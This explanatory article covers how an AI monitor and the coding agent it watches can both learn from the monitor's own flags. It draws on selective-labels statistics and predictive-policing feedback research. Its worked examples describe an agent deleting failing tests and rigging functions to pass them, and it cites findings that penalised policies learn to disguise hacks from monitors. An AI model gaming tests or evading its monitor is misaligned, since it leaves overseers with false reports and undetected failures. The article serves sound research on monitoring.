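# When an AI monitor and the model it watches learn from the same deployment logs

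## How one deployment log comes to train both the monitor and the model

AI developers keep transcripts of what their models do in real use, and some run a second AI system, called a monitor, over those transcripts to look for misbehaviour. When the monitor flags a transcript, the developer can use it both to retrain the monitor and to train the model to behave better. This is economical because real failures are rare and labelled examples of them cost money. But a failure that the monitor misses yields no training example for either system, so the monitor may keep missing it and the model may keep repeating it.

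From here on, the *policy* is the deployed model being monitored. The developer later fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. (The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The *monitor* is a separate classifier or AI model that reads the policy's transcripts and flags suspected failures. The *deployment log* stores those transcripts, with any flags and labels attached. In a *shared-log loop*, flags on one log decide what both the monitor and the policy learn next.

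### The path of one transcript

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, and an engineer asks it to make a failing test suite pass. The agent deletes the two failing tests and reports that the job is done. The log stores a transcript of the request, each command and the closing message. Later, the monitor reads the transcript and gives it a score of 0.91, the estimated probability that it contains a failure. The score is above the company's threshold of 0.8, so the company flags the transcript for a human reviewer, who reads it and labels it a failure.

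The developer then uses that label to train both the monitor and the policy. In monitor retraining, the transcript serves as an example of behaviour to flag, so the next monitor should score similar cases higher. In policy fine-tuning, the developer might penalise the deletion or pair the request with a better response in which the agent repairs the code. If this works, the next policy will delete fewer tests.

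In a variant of this example, the agent leaves the tests alone and rewrites the function to return the exact answers they expect, which makes it useless for anything else. The monitor returns 0.35, so nobody reviews or labels the transcript, and neither training run receives a failure example from it. This is a *miss*, a real failure that the monitor does not flag. If the monitor scored it low for the same reason that the policy did it, the failure is a *shared miss*. This could happen if both descend from one base model that treats passing tests as success. The engineer may still find the trick a month later and complain. Such an *outside report* reaches the developer without passing through the monitor.

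Real pipelines have more stages at which a failure can be lost. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers the AI agents that developers use for their own work. In this setting, monitors flag transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers judge the flagged ones and decide how to respond. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any reviewer sees it.

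Leaving those filters aside, and assuming that reviewers judge correctly, every transcript has one of four outcomes:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real failure** | Reviewer confirms the failure; both training runs can use the label | Miss: no review, no label |
| **No failure** | False alarm: reviewer marks it harmless; the monitor can learn from the correction | No review, no label |

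The two outcomes on the right, a missed failure and an uneventful coding session, look exactly alike in the log because both are transcripts with no flag and no label. Together they make up nearly the whole log, and the developer has to decide what to do with them.

### Unflagged as clean, or unflagged as unlabelled

One option is to train on unflagged transcripts as clean examples. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) formalizes a close parallel in medicine. Many hospital datasets record patients who never had a laboratory test for a disease as not having it. If *y* is the patient's true condition (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and *t* is 1 when a clinician orders the test and 0 otherwise, the recorded label is *y* × *t*, so an ill patient who wasn't tested is recorded as 0.

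The same product describes a log that counts every unflagged transcript as free of failure. The transcript with the rigged function enters the monitor's next training set as an example of good conduct, and retraining pushes its score below 0.35. If the developer also fine-tunes the policy on unflagged transcripts as examples of good work, this trains the policy to rig functions. A larger log does not average out the errors, because they all record failures as good conduct. Chang and Wiens give the example of heart disease, for which doctors test women too seldom. A model trained on those records may recommend testing less often for women than for men, which would widen the gap.

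The other option is to leave unflagged transcripts out of the training data. A missed case then does no direct damage, but neither system learns from it. How the two systems handle rigged functions after retraining depends on how far they generalise from the labelled cases. A monitor that has seen many deleted tests may or may not learn to recognise a rigged function. Chang and Wiens note that training only on tested patients can discard a large part of the data and may not generalise to untested patients.

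### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes settings in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. In bail cases, for example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, a bank sees repayment only on loans it grants. In the shared-log loop, the earlier decision is whether to flag a transcript, and the labels are *selective* because they exist only for flagged transcripts.

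In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) write *X* for the features of a case, *Y* for the true outcome and *D* = 1 for the decision that reveals it. A model trained on the revealed outcomes estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), but its users want P(*Y* | *X*). Similarly, a monitor retrained on flagged transcripts learns to estimate whether a transcript is a failure, given that the previous monitor flagged it. This is useful for rechecking transcripts the previous monitor flagged, but it gives no direct information about the ones it didn't flag.

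The feedback is also more direct than in the bail case, where judges determine which outcomes are observed and a separate algorithm learns from them. Here the monitor's own flags determine the labels used to train its successor, so a blind spot can pass from one version to the next. A similar feedback loop in predictive policing can reinforce itself.

The standard statistical correction for selection is to weight each labeled case by 1 / P(*D* = 1 | *X*), the inverse of its chance of getting a label. If judges release one in four defendants of a certain kind, for example, an analyst can count each released defendant of that kind four times, so that the released also represent the detained. This works only if nothing outside the recorded features influences both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of case has some chance of a label. De-Arteaga and her co-authors argue that selective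 labels routinely break the second condition, called *positivity* or overlap. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no such defendant is ever released, the weight would be one divided by zero, and there is no released defendant to apply it to.

A monitor with a fixed threshold is close to the worst case for missing labels. Different judges sometimes make different decisions about similar defendants, and researchers can exploit the difference. A single monitor that always gives the same transcript the same score provides no such variation, so transcripts scoring below the 0.8 threshold have no chance of being labelled. Chang and Wiens warn that threshold-based testing leaves "holes" in the labelled data, and their correction method cannot learn where the probability of a test is zero. A retrained model may learn to recognise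 some missed failures from similar ones that scored above the threshold, but a type of failure that always scores low provides no such examples.

There is still a reasonable argument for treating unflagged transcripts as clean. De-Arteaga and her co-authors propose that where experts decide a type of case consistently, their decision should be used in place of the missing outcome. They tested this on the first referrals of 47,305 children to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The records include whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a call worker had sent the case for investigation. Using the workers' decisions to fill in missing outcomes made little difference on the real records. They then built a partly synthetic version in which the workers were right, by design, about every case they turned away. A model trained only on investigated cases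 did badly on those the workers had confidently dismissed, and this weakness was visible only when the test data included them. A monitor retrained only on flagged transcripts could fail in the same way, raising alarms over ordinary work that it never saw in training.

The argument holds as long as consistency is a sign of competence. In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) concede that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot show which. This is a serious objection in the case of shared misses, because a monitor that passes every rigged function is perfectly consistent but wrong each time.

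Another way to restore positivity is to label some transcripts regardless of their score. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for an early moderation classifier that detected hateful, sexual or violent text. The current version of the classifier scored a large random sample of production traffic. Human annotators then labelled some texts picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The random picks give every kind of text some chance of being labelled.

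Their results also show why a developer would want to choose texts by score. In a trial with three rounds of retraining, the team scored 500,000 production texts per round and chose about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the texts chosen with the classifier's help contained something undesired, against 3.4% of texts chosen at random, and training on them improved the classifier more in every category. Hateful threats made up 0.03% of the random texts, so labelling 2,000 random texts would find fewer than one on average. Selecting by score clearly works for failures that the classifier already partly recognises. The trial tested only the monitor's half of the loop, since nobody fine-tuned a policy on the results.

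### What the log can measure

Selective labels distort evaluation as well as training. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) attributes the problem to the evaluation data coming from the same decision system that one hopes to improve.

If a monitor flags 500 of the 100,000 transcripts in a log and reviewers confirm 400 of those flagged as failures, its *precision*, the share of flags that are real failures, is 80%. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, so it also depends on how many it missed. Recall is 80% (400 of 500) if the 99,500 unflagged transcripts contain 100 failures, but 20% (400 of 2,000) if they contain 1,600. The log is identical in both cases, and on its own it is compatible with any recall from 0.4% to 100%.

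The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags, is much easier to estimate. It is about 0.1% in either scenario, because almost the whole log is harmless and even 1,600 hidden failures barely change the total. The developer can therefore measure false alarms well but has very little information about misses. This also limits how well the team can choose a threshold. Reviewers have read everything above 0.8, so the team can work out how many failures it would stop catching if it raised the threshold to 0.9, but not how many more it would catch if it lowered the threshold to 0.7. The team also cannot tell from a falling count of confirmed failures whether the policy is failing less often or failing in ways the monitor does not flag.

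Checks on the labels can have the same gap. When Markov and colleagues audited their annotators, they drew ten texts per category that annotators had labelled undesired and, to estimate recall, ten that the classifier scored above 50%. They didn't sample at random because random draws produced too few undesired texts to be informative. But this meant the audit could not include a harmful text that an annotator had passed and the classifier had scored low.

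### What developers have published

Public documents confirm only parts of this loop, and an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, since replaced, comes closest to describing the training of both the monitor and the model. When Anthropic's systems flagged a user's content as a possible breach of its usage rules, the company could detach the content from the user's ID and train "trust and safety classification models and internal generative models" on it. Otherwise, Anthropic could train on a consumer's conversation only if the user reported it or opted in. The flags concerned misuse of the service, which overlaps only partly with misconduct by the model, and Anthropic did not specify what it trained the generative models to do.

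The company changed these terms in 2025, and consumer chats may now train Anthropic's models unless the user opts out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Even after an opt-out, Anthropic will use flagged conversations to improve detection, enforce its rules or advance safety research, according to a clause reproduced by the contract tracker ConductAtlas. What the company can learn from users who opt out therefore still depends on which chats are flagged or reported. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, so if a monitor's miss comes to light after two months, there may be no transcript left to label.

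OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses a model that works alone for long stretches. During limited internal use, OpenAI observed failures that its existing tests had not captured, and it paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions. The same incidents shaped both the model and the monitor, but OpenAI did not state whether it trained either one on the transcripts themselves.

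GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about offline monitoring of their internal agents, and it judges this too little information for outsiders to assess how well the monitors work. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. The developer can compute recall because it knows how many failures it planted, but the figure applies to real failures only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

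Neither company appears to have published what it does with unflagged transcripts when it assembles training data. That choice determines whether bad behaviour the monitor missed goes unused or enters training as an example of good behaviour. No published experiment appears to run both halves of the loop together on language models, so the available evidence comes from systems that contain one half or the other.

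## A worked example: reported failures fall faster than real ones

This example uses invented numbers to show how far the count of flagged failures and the count of real ones can differ in a shared-log loop. Suppose the coding agent produces one million transcripts in each round of deployment and fails in two ways. In 1,000 transcripts it deletes failing tests (kind A), and in another 1,000 it rigs a function to return the answers the tests expect (kind B). The monitor catches 90% of the deleted tests but only 2% of the rigged functions, the few that score above its threshold. Reviewers confirm every real failure it flags.

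After each round, the developer fine-tunes the policy on the confirmed failures. The more failures of a kind the monitor catches, the more examples the developer has to train against, so the calculation assumes that fine-tuning multiplies the rate of each kind by

1 − 0.8 × recall

If the monitor caught every failure of some kind, one round of fine-tuning would therefore remove 80% of them. One round multiplies the number of deleted tests by 1 − 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.28 and the number of rigged functions by 1 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.984. Traffic and, for now, the monitor stay constant.

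| | Deleted tests (A) | Rigged functions (B) | All real failures | Flagged failures | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 920 | 46% |
| After one round of fine-tuning | 280 | 984 | 1,264 | 272 | 21% |
| After two rounds | 78 | 968 | 1,047 | 90 | 9% |

Flagged failures fall by 90% and real failures by 48%, but the developer sees only the flagged ones. Overall recall drops from 46% to about 9% because the mix of failures changes, even though the monitor still catches the same share of each kind. Deleted tests, which the monitor is good at catching, made up half of the failures at first. After two rounds, more than nine in ten are rigged functions.

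A recall figure can therefore go out of date even if the monitor doesn't change. Suppose the developer measured the monitor's 46% recall correctly at launch and still relied on it two rounds later. Dividing 90 flagged failures by 0.46 gives an estimate of about 196 real failures, less than a fifth of the true number. More rounds don't help much either. After ten rounds the deleted tests are almost gone, but about 851 rigged functions remain, and the monitor flags 17 of them.

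The gap arises because the monitor catches one kind of failure more often than the other. If it missed failures at random and caught 46% of each kind, it would still flag 920 failures at the start. After two rounds there would be about 799 real failures and 367 flagged ones, each down 60%. Recall would still be 46%, so the developer would miss more than half of the failures but would measure the decline correctly.

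Some experimental evidence suggests that random misses do less harm. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied policies trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty whenever a monitor detected reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Monitors with random errors curbed the hacking at least as well as equally accurate monitors whose errors followed a pattern. This result applies only to the policy's half of the loop, and a penalty during reinforcement learning puts more direct pressure on the policy than occasional fine-tuning on a log.

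### Retraining the monitor on its own flags

Now suppose the developer also retrains the monitor and counts unflagged transcripts as clean. The rigged functions from the first log then enter its training set as 20 failures and 980 clean examples. Assume the new monitor can recognise a rigged function but can't tell the 20 apart from the 980. If it is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the frequencies in its training data, it will give every such transcript a failure score of 0.02. This is far below the threshold of 0.8, so it stops flagging even the few that the old monitor caught.

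Meanwhile, the monitor appears to improve. The training set labels 900 deleted tests as failures and 100 as clean, so on the same assumption the new monitor gives every deleted test a score of 0.90 and flags it. This raises its recall on deleted tests from 90% to 100%. Over the next three logs, flagged failures fall toward zero (280, 56, then 11), while 984 rigged functions remain in every log because nothing trains the policy against them any more.

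The 2% follows from a general result in machine learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for data in which some positive cases carry a label and everything else carries none. Write *y* = 1 for a real failure, *s* = 1 for a labelled one, and *e*(*x*) for the chance that a failure with features *x* gets its label. A classifier trained with the unlabelled cases as negatives estimates

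P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *e*(*x*) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*)

The monitor learns the chance that somebody labelled the case as a failure. For a rigged function, this is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, even when the function is certainly rigged.

Failures in this example don't all have the same chance of a label. If they did, all scores would shrink by the same factor, their ranking would stay correct, and dividing by that factor would restore the true probabilities. Bekker and Davis note that most methods in the field assume an equal chance. Here, the overall share of failures with a label is 0.46. Dividing by it turns the 0.90 for deleted tests into 1.96, which isn't a probability, and the 0.02 for rigged functions into 0.04, which is still far below the threshold. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled cases may be the ones that are easier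 to obtain or more obviously positive, which is probably true of a monitor's flags.

Dividing each score by the right factor for its kind would work, since 0.02 / 0.02 = 1. But the developer would have to know that the monitor catches only 2% of rigged functions, and can't learn that from the log. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes learning without knowing this probability as an ill-defined problem unless one adds further assumptions.

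If the developer leaves unflagged transcripts out instead, the monitor keeps what it has learned about rigged functions but gains very few new examples of them. The three logs in the first table contain about 1,223 flagged deletions and 59 flagged rigged functions. A capable model might learn a pattern from 59 examples, but the monitor selected them, so they may well be the crude cases or those that look most like a deleted test.

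Training a monitor on narrow examples can also make it worse at catching the failures they leave out. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to act as a monitor. Training it on explicit safety violations in code cut its miss rate for those violations from 59% to zero. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code, which means exploiting loopholes in a task, for example with a rigged function, rose to 86%. After training on the full set of 153,581 examples, the monitor still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% for the model before fine-tuning.

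One training set, made up of questions and answers showing sycophancy and bias, produced a monitor with few misses in almost every category. But the monitor also flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless cases, too many for most reviewers to use it. Yang and colleagues built their examples deliberately instead of taking them from an earlier monitor's flags, so selective labels did not cause the poor carry-over. A log that counts misses as clean would have this problem and false labels as well.

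### Whether fixing caught failures fixes the others

The calculation so far assumes that training the policy not to delete tests does almost nothing to stop it from rigging functions. This assumption is the most open to challenge, because both are ways to make tests pass without doing the work, and a policy that learns to stop one might well stop the other.

Suppose that deleted tests fall by 72% a round and rigged functions by half as much, 36%. After two rounds, about 488 real failures remain and the monitor flags 79. If rigged functions also fall by 72% a round, 157 remain and it flags 72. Some failures may also change form, because an agent that has stopped deleting tests still has a test suite it can't pass. The last row below assumes that half of the deletions each round prevents turn into rigged functions.

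| Effect on rigged functions of training against deleted tests | Real failures after two rounds | Flagged failures after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the first table | 1,047 | 90 |
| They fall by half as much as deleted tests | 488 | 79 |
| They fall by just as much | 157 | 72 |
| Half of the prevented deletions become rigged functions | 1,502 | 99 |

Real failures differ almost tenfold between the best and worst rows, yet flagged failures fall by 89% to 92% in all four. A developer who watched only the flags could hardly tell which row applied, and with ordinary monthly variation in traffic, it probably couldn't tell at all.

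Answering the question therefore requires evidence from outside the log. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers held out one more benchmark as a test that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, models trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The selected methods also did better in almost every comparison in Petri, a tool in which another AI invents new scenarios over several turns, and they kept their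 gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In another trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 of these examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

These results are strong evidence that training against known examples can fix more than those examples. But Chen and colleagues chose each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks used in the search. For instance, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as two mechanisms, and accept that a fix for one may not transfer to the other. Their tests therefore show that a fix can transfer to new scenarios, topics and formats of the same failure, but give less reason to expect it to transfer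 to a different failure. The developer doesn't know whether rigging a function is a new format of deleting a test or a different failure.

The carry-over also depended on training against several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let a team of agents work on only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. They repeated the trial on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. On the benchmarks a team had not worked on, its winning method changed the average score by at most 0.03.

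A developer whose monitor has narrow recall is in much the same position as those single-benchmark teams. The developer may collect thousands of confirmed failures, but if nearly all of them are deleted tests, the policy has little variety to generalise from. More rounds don't add variety, because the same monitor selects the examples each time.

Chen and colleagues also found a hint that benchmark scores can improve more than actual behavior does. They ranked the methods for reducing deception by benchmark score and audited four of them with Petri, where a lower score is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The top method's better benchmark score brought no visible improvement over the middle one in the audit. The researchers caution that four methods are too few to establish a plateau, and small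 models may have little room left to improve.

Chen and colleagues first posted the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title now limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and that limit matters most for the loop. The study lists unknown and rare failures as an open problem because, without a benchmark, its agents have no score to improve. Likewise, the loop can't work on a failure that the monitor never flags until somebody else notices it.

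Redwood Research warns, in a single remark in its post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, that selecting against the reward hacking a developer observes might push the AI towards misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected. This is the pessimistic case, which corresponds to the last row of the table. Redwood presents it as a possibility and does not measure how often it happens.

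On this evidence, the first row is probably too pessimistic for failures that share a mechanism, if the monitor catches several forms of them. It may be about right for a failure that has its own mechanism or is related to only one narrow type of flagged case. The last row is the least certain, because Chen and colleagues did not set out to count failures that had changed form.

### Selection without deception

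Rigged functions persist in this example because almost no training example penalises them. They would persist even if the policy had no information about the monitor, so their survival does not show that the policy has learned to fool it. Deception would mean that the policy rigs functions because the monitor doesn't notice them, or disguises them to keep the monitor from noticing them.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make a similar separation for AI agents that carry out safety research. They argue that, even without sabotage by an agent, the research could look compelling while containing critical undetected errors. According to a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one reason is that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Correcting the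 visible mistakes is enough to produce this concentration, whatever the agent's aims. The argument concerns research outputs, and neither source tests it on a deployed policy and its log.

Deception, or something close to it, can also occur. Wong and colleagues found that policies penalized by a monitor can learn evasive habits, such as surrounding a hack with reassuring explanation. This goes beyond selection among existing failures, because the policy changes how a failure looks, which lowers the monitor's recall on that kind of failure. In the first table, by contrast, recall on deleted tests stays at 90% throughout.

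A drop in recall within one kind of failure does not by itself show that the policy has learned to hide that failure, because selection can produce the same drop. Suppose the 100 deleted tests that the monitor missed at the start all belonged to one subtype, such as deletions buried in a large clean-up of old files. If the monitor catches all of the other 900 and none of these, two rounds of fine-tuning leave 36 plain deletions and 100 buried ones. Recall on deleted tests has then fallen from 90% to 26%, even though the policy has not learned to hide anything.

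## Predictive policing: patrols that find crime only where they are sent

Predictive policing software forecasts crime from past police records, and police forces use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. Officers record the crimes they find on those patrols, and the software uses those records to make its next forecast. A patrol is therefore like a flag in a deployment log, since both determine where people look and so where new data come from. Nothing in this loop corresponds to fine-tuning the watched model, so the comparison applies mainly to how the monitor learns. For that part, researchers have an exact mathematical model and some real-world evidence.

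### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the algorithm of PredPol, a leading commercial system, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm, adapted from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks, predicts a crime rate for each small square of the city. It starts with a background rate and adds an amount for each recent crime that shrinks with time. The squares with the highest predicted rates get extra patrols the next day. The calculation uses only recorded crimes, so an unrecorded crime can't raise the forecast for its square.

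To check the police records, Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police made about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The algorithm mostly picked places that the records already over-represented. It would have exposed black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly the same.

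A skewed starting record is enough to explain this result. To study the feedback itself, Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, added 20% to the crimes observed wherever it sent patrols, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept widening.

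The simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime, but it doesn't test whether they do, because the 20% was an assumption. Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimate of drug use. Even a representative record becomes unrepresentative once patrols add discoveries from only some places.

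### One officer, two areas and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn of coloured balls represents the system's current belief. Red balls stand for crime recorded in A and black balls for crime recorded in B, so the share of red balls is A's believed share of crime. Each day has three steps:

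1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the area of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, add one more ball of that colour.

The other area gains no ball, however much crime happens there, because no officer is there to find it. The model's other assumptions are favorable to the police. The officer finds crime at the area's true rate, without prejudice, and the aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime.

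If both areas have the same crime rate, the right answer is an even split, but the urn has no tendency to find it. For an urn that starts with n_r red balls and n_b black ones, the long-run share of red is a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_r, n_b), whose density at x is proportional to

x^(n_r − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_b − 1)

The crime rate doesn't appear in this formula. The distribution's average is n_r / (n_r + n_b), the system's initial estimate, and its spread shrinks as the starting counts grow. Starting with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Starting with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, area A almost certainly ends up with between 57% and 66% of the patrols, even though only half the crime happens there. More patrols don't correct this, because they add balls in roughly the proportions already in the urn.

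Now let the rates differ slightly, with a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and 11% on a visit to B. A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. Instead, the urn ends up sending every patrol to B, whatever the starting counts. If x is the current share of red balls, the chance that the next ball added is red is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

Suppose the urn holds the correct share of red balls, 47.6%. Only 45.2% of new balls would be red, because B's higher crime rate counts twice. B gets more patrols, and each of those patrols is more likely to find a crime. The share of red balls therefore tends to fall from any starting point and settles only at zero.

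But the drift can be extremely slow. In the long run, the ratio of black to red balls grows roughly as the eleventh root of the number of black balls. To move from an even split to nine patrols in ten for B, the number of black balls would have to grow about 9^11 times, or 31 billion. Over any period a city could observe, the starting counts would matter far more than the gap between 10% and 11%. A larger gap speeds up the drift, and so does a short memory, since old records then no longer slow changes in the belief.

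Ensign and colleagues included both in a simulation built on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. They took the starting counts from past incident records: 609 for the area with the most, 379 for the second and 7 for an area chosen at random. They set the true daily rates to the estimated levels of drug use in those areas, 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The top area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but only about 1.6 times the estimated drug use. Its correct share of patrols was 56.7% when paired with the second area and 61.0% when paired with the random one. With only discovered crime in the data, the simulation converged on sending all patrols to the top area in both pairings.

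### What residents' reports change

Police records also contain crimes that residents report, and those calls come in whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues separate these *reported* incidents from the *discovered* incidents that officers find on patrol. Let w_d be the weight of discovered incidents in the data and w_r the weight of reported ones, with w_d + w_r = 1. If both kinds track the true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, A's long-run share of patrols, x, solves

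w_d(λ_B − λ_A)x² − [w_d(λ_B − λ_A) + w_r(λ_A + λ_B)]x + w_r λ_A = 0

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, this becomes 0.005x² − 0.11x + 0.05 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 0.464. Area A therefore gets 46.4% of the patrols, slightly short of the correct 47.6% but far from the zero it gets without reports. Other weights give the following results:

| Weight of residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
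|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 94% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Even a weight of 1% keeps A from disappearing, because calls from its residents still add red balls after officers have almost stopped going there. But some error remains as long as discoveries count at all and the crime rates differ, and a larger difference between the rates can increase the error. In the Oakland comparisons with equal weights, the formula gives the top area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7% in one, and about 66% instead of 61.0% in the other.

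The row for 94% is probably the most realistic for ordinary crime. Victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports and police on the scene only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). If discoveries were weighted at 6%, the loop would barely affect the example. This considerably weakens the runaway result for crimes such as burglary, which victims can report themselves. It weakens the result much less for drug possession or traffic offences, which are often discovered only because an officer is looking.

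Reports also have gaps. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used synthetic crime data for Bogotá in which victims in some districts reported less than in others. The forecasts placed fewer hotspots in the districts that reported less, whatever their actual crime rate, even without any feedback from patrols. Policing can also affect reporting. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research that residents are more willing to report crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. Patrols that residents resent could therefore reduce the calls that would correct the forecast.

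### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues repair the urn by changing its third step. When the officer finds a crime, the system draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. The officer visits A with probability x and finds a crime there with probability λ_A, and the record survives with probability 1 − x. The expected number of new balls per day is therefore

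- for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

Both lines contain the factor x(1 − x), so the balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, and the proportions in the urn converge to the true shares of crime.

Suppose an officer spends 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, leaving about nine from each area.

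Throwing records away like this amounts to inverse-probability weighting, the correction statisticians use for selective labels. The weighted version, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, keeps all 100 records and divides each by the chance that its area was patrolled. The 90 crimes in A then count as 90 / 0.9 = 100, and the 10 in B as 10 / 0.1 = 100. Weighting wastes less data, but both methods become erratic when patrols to an area are rare. If an area has a 1% chance of being patrolled, a single crime found there counts as 100.

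A police force could apply the correction without access to the vendor's software, because it changes only the input data. Ensign and colleagues tried it with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. With ordinary inputs, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares, while filtered inputs kept them fluctuating around those shares, though still with considerable noise. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise.

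Like any inverse-probability weighting, it also fails for an area with no chance of a patrol. The simulation avoided this by choosing the patrolled area at random, with probabilities proportional to the forecasts. Real deployments can use a fixed cutoff instead. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a large US jurisdiction where, for each district and shift, PredPol selected the 24 boxes with the highest predicted risk, each 500 feet square. The box ranked 25th got no directed patrol, even if its score was close to that of the 24th.

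Patrol locations still varied under this hard cutoff. Of the 1,924 boxes that appeared on the original version of the list at least once in about nine months, almost half were on it for fewer than six day shifts. New crimes, including those that victims reported, kept changing the ranking. Officers also visited the boxes only between calls for service, so their other work still took them around the rest of the district.

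### Later simulations and real patrols

Some later work suggests that the loop can form without a biased record or PredPol's algorithm. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, scattered crimes at random over a grid and still found feedback loops, which they attributed to the choice of model. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, dispute that explanation. The earlier simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas, so scarce patrols alone could have produced the hotspots. The hotspots did not form when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback, which also suggests that the model was not the only cause.

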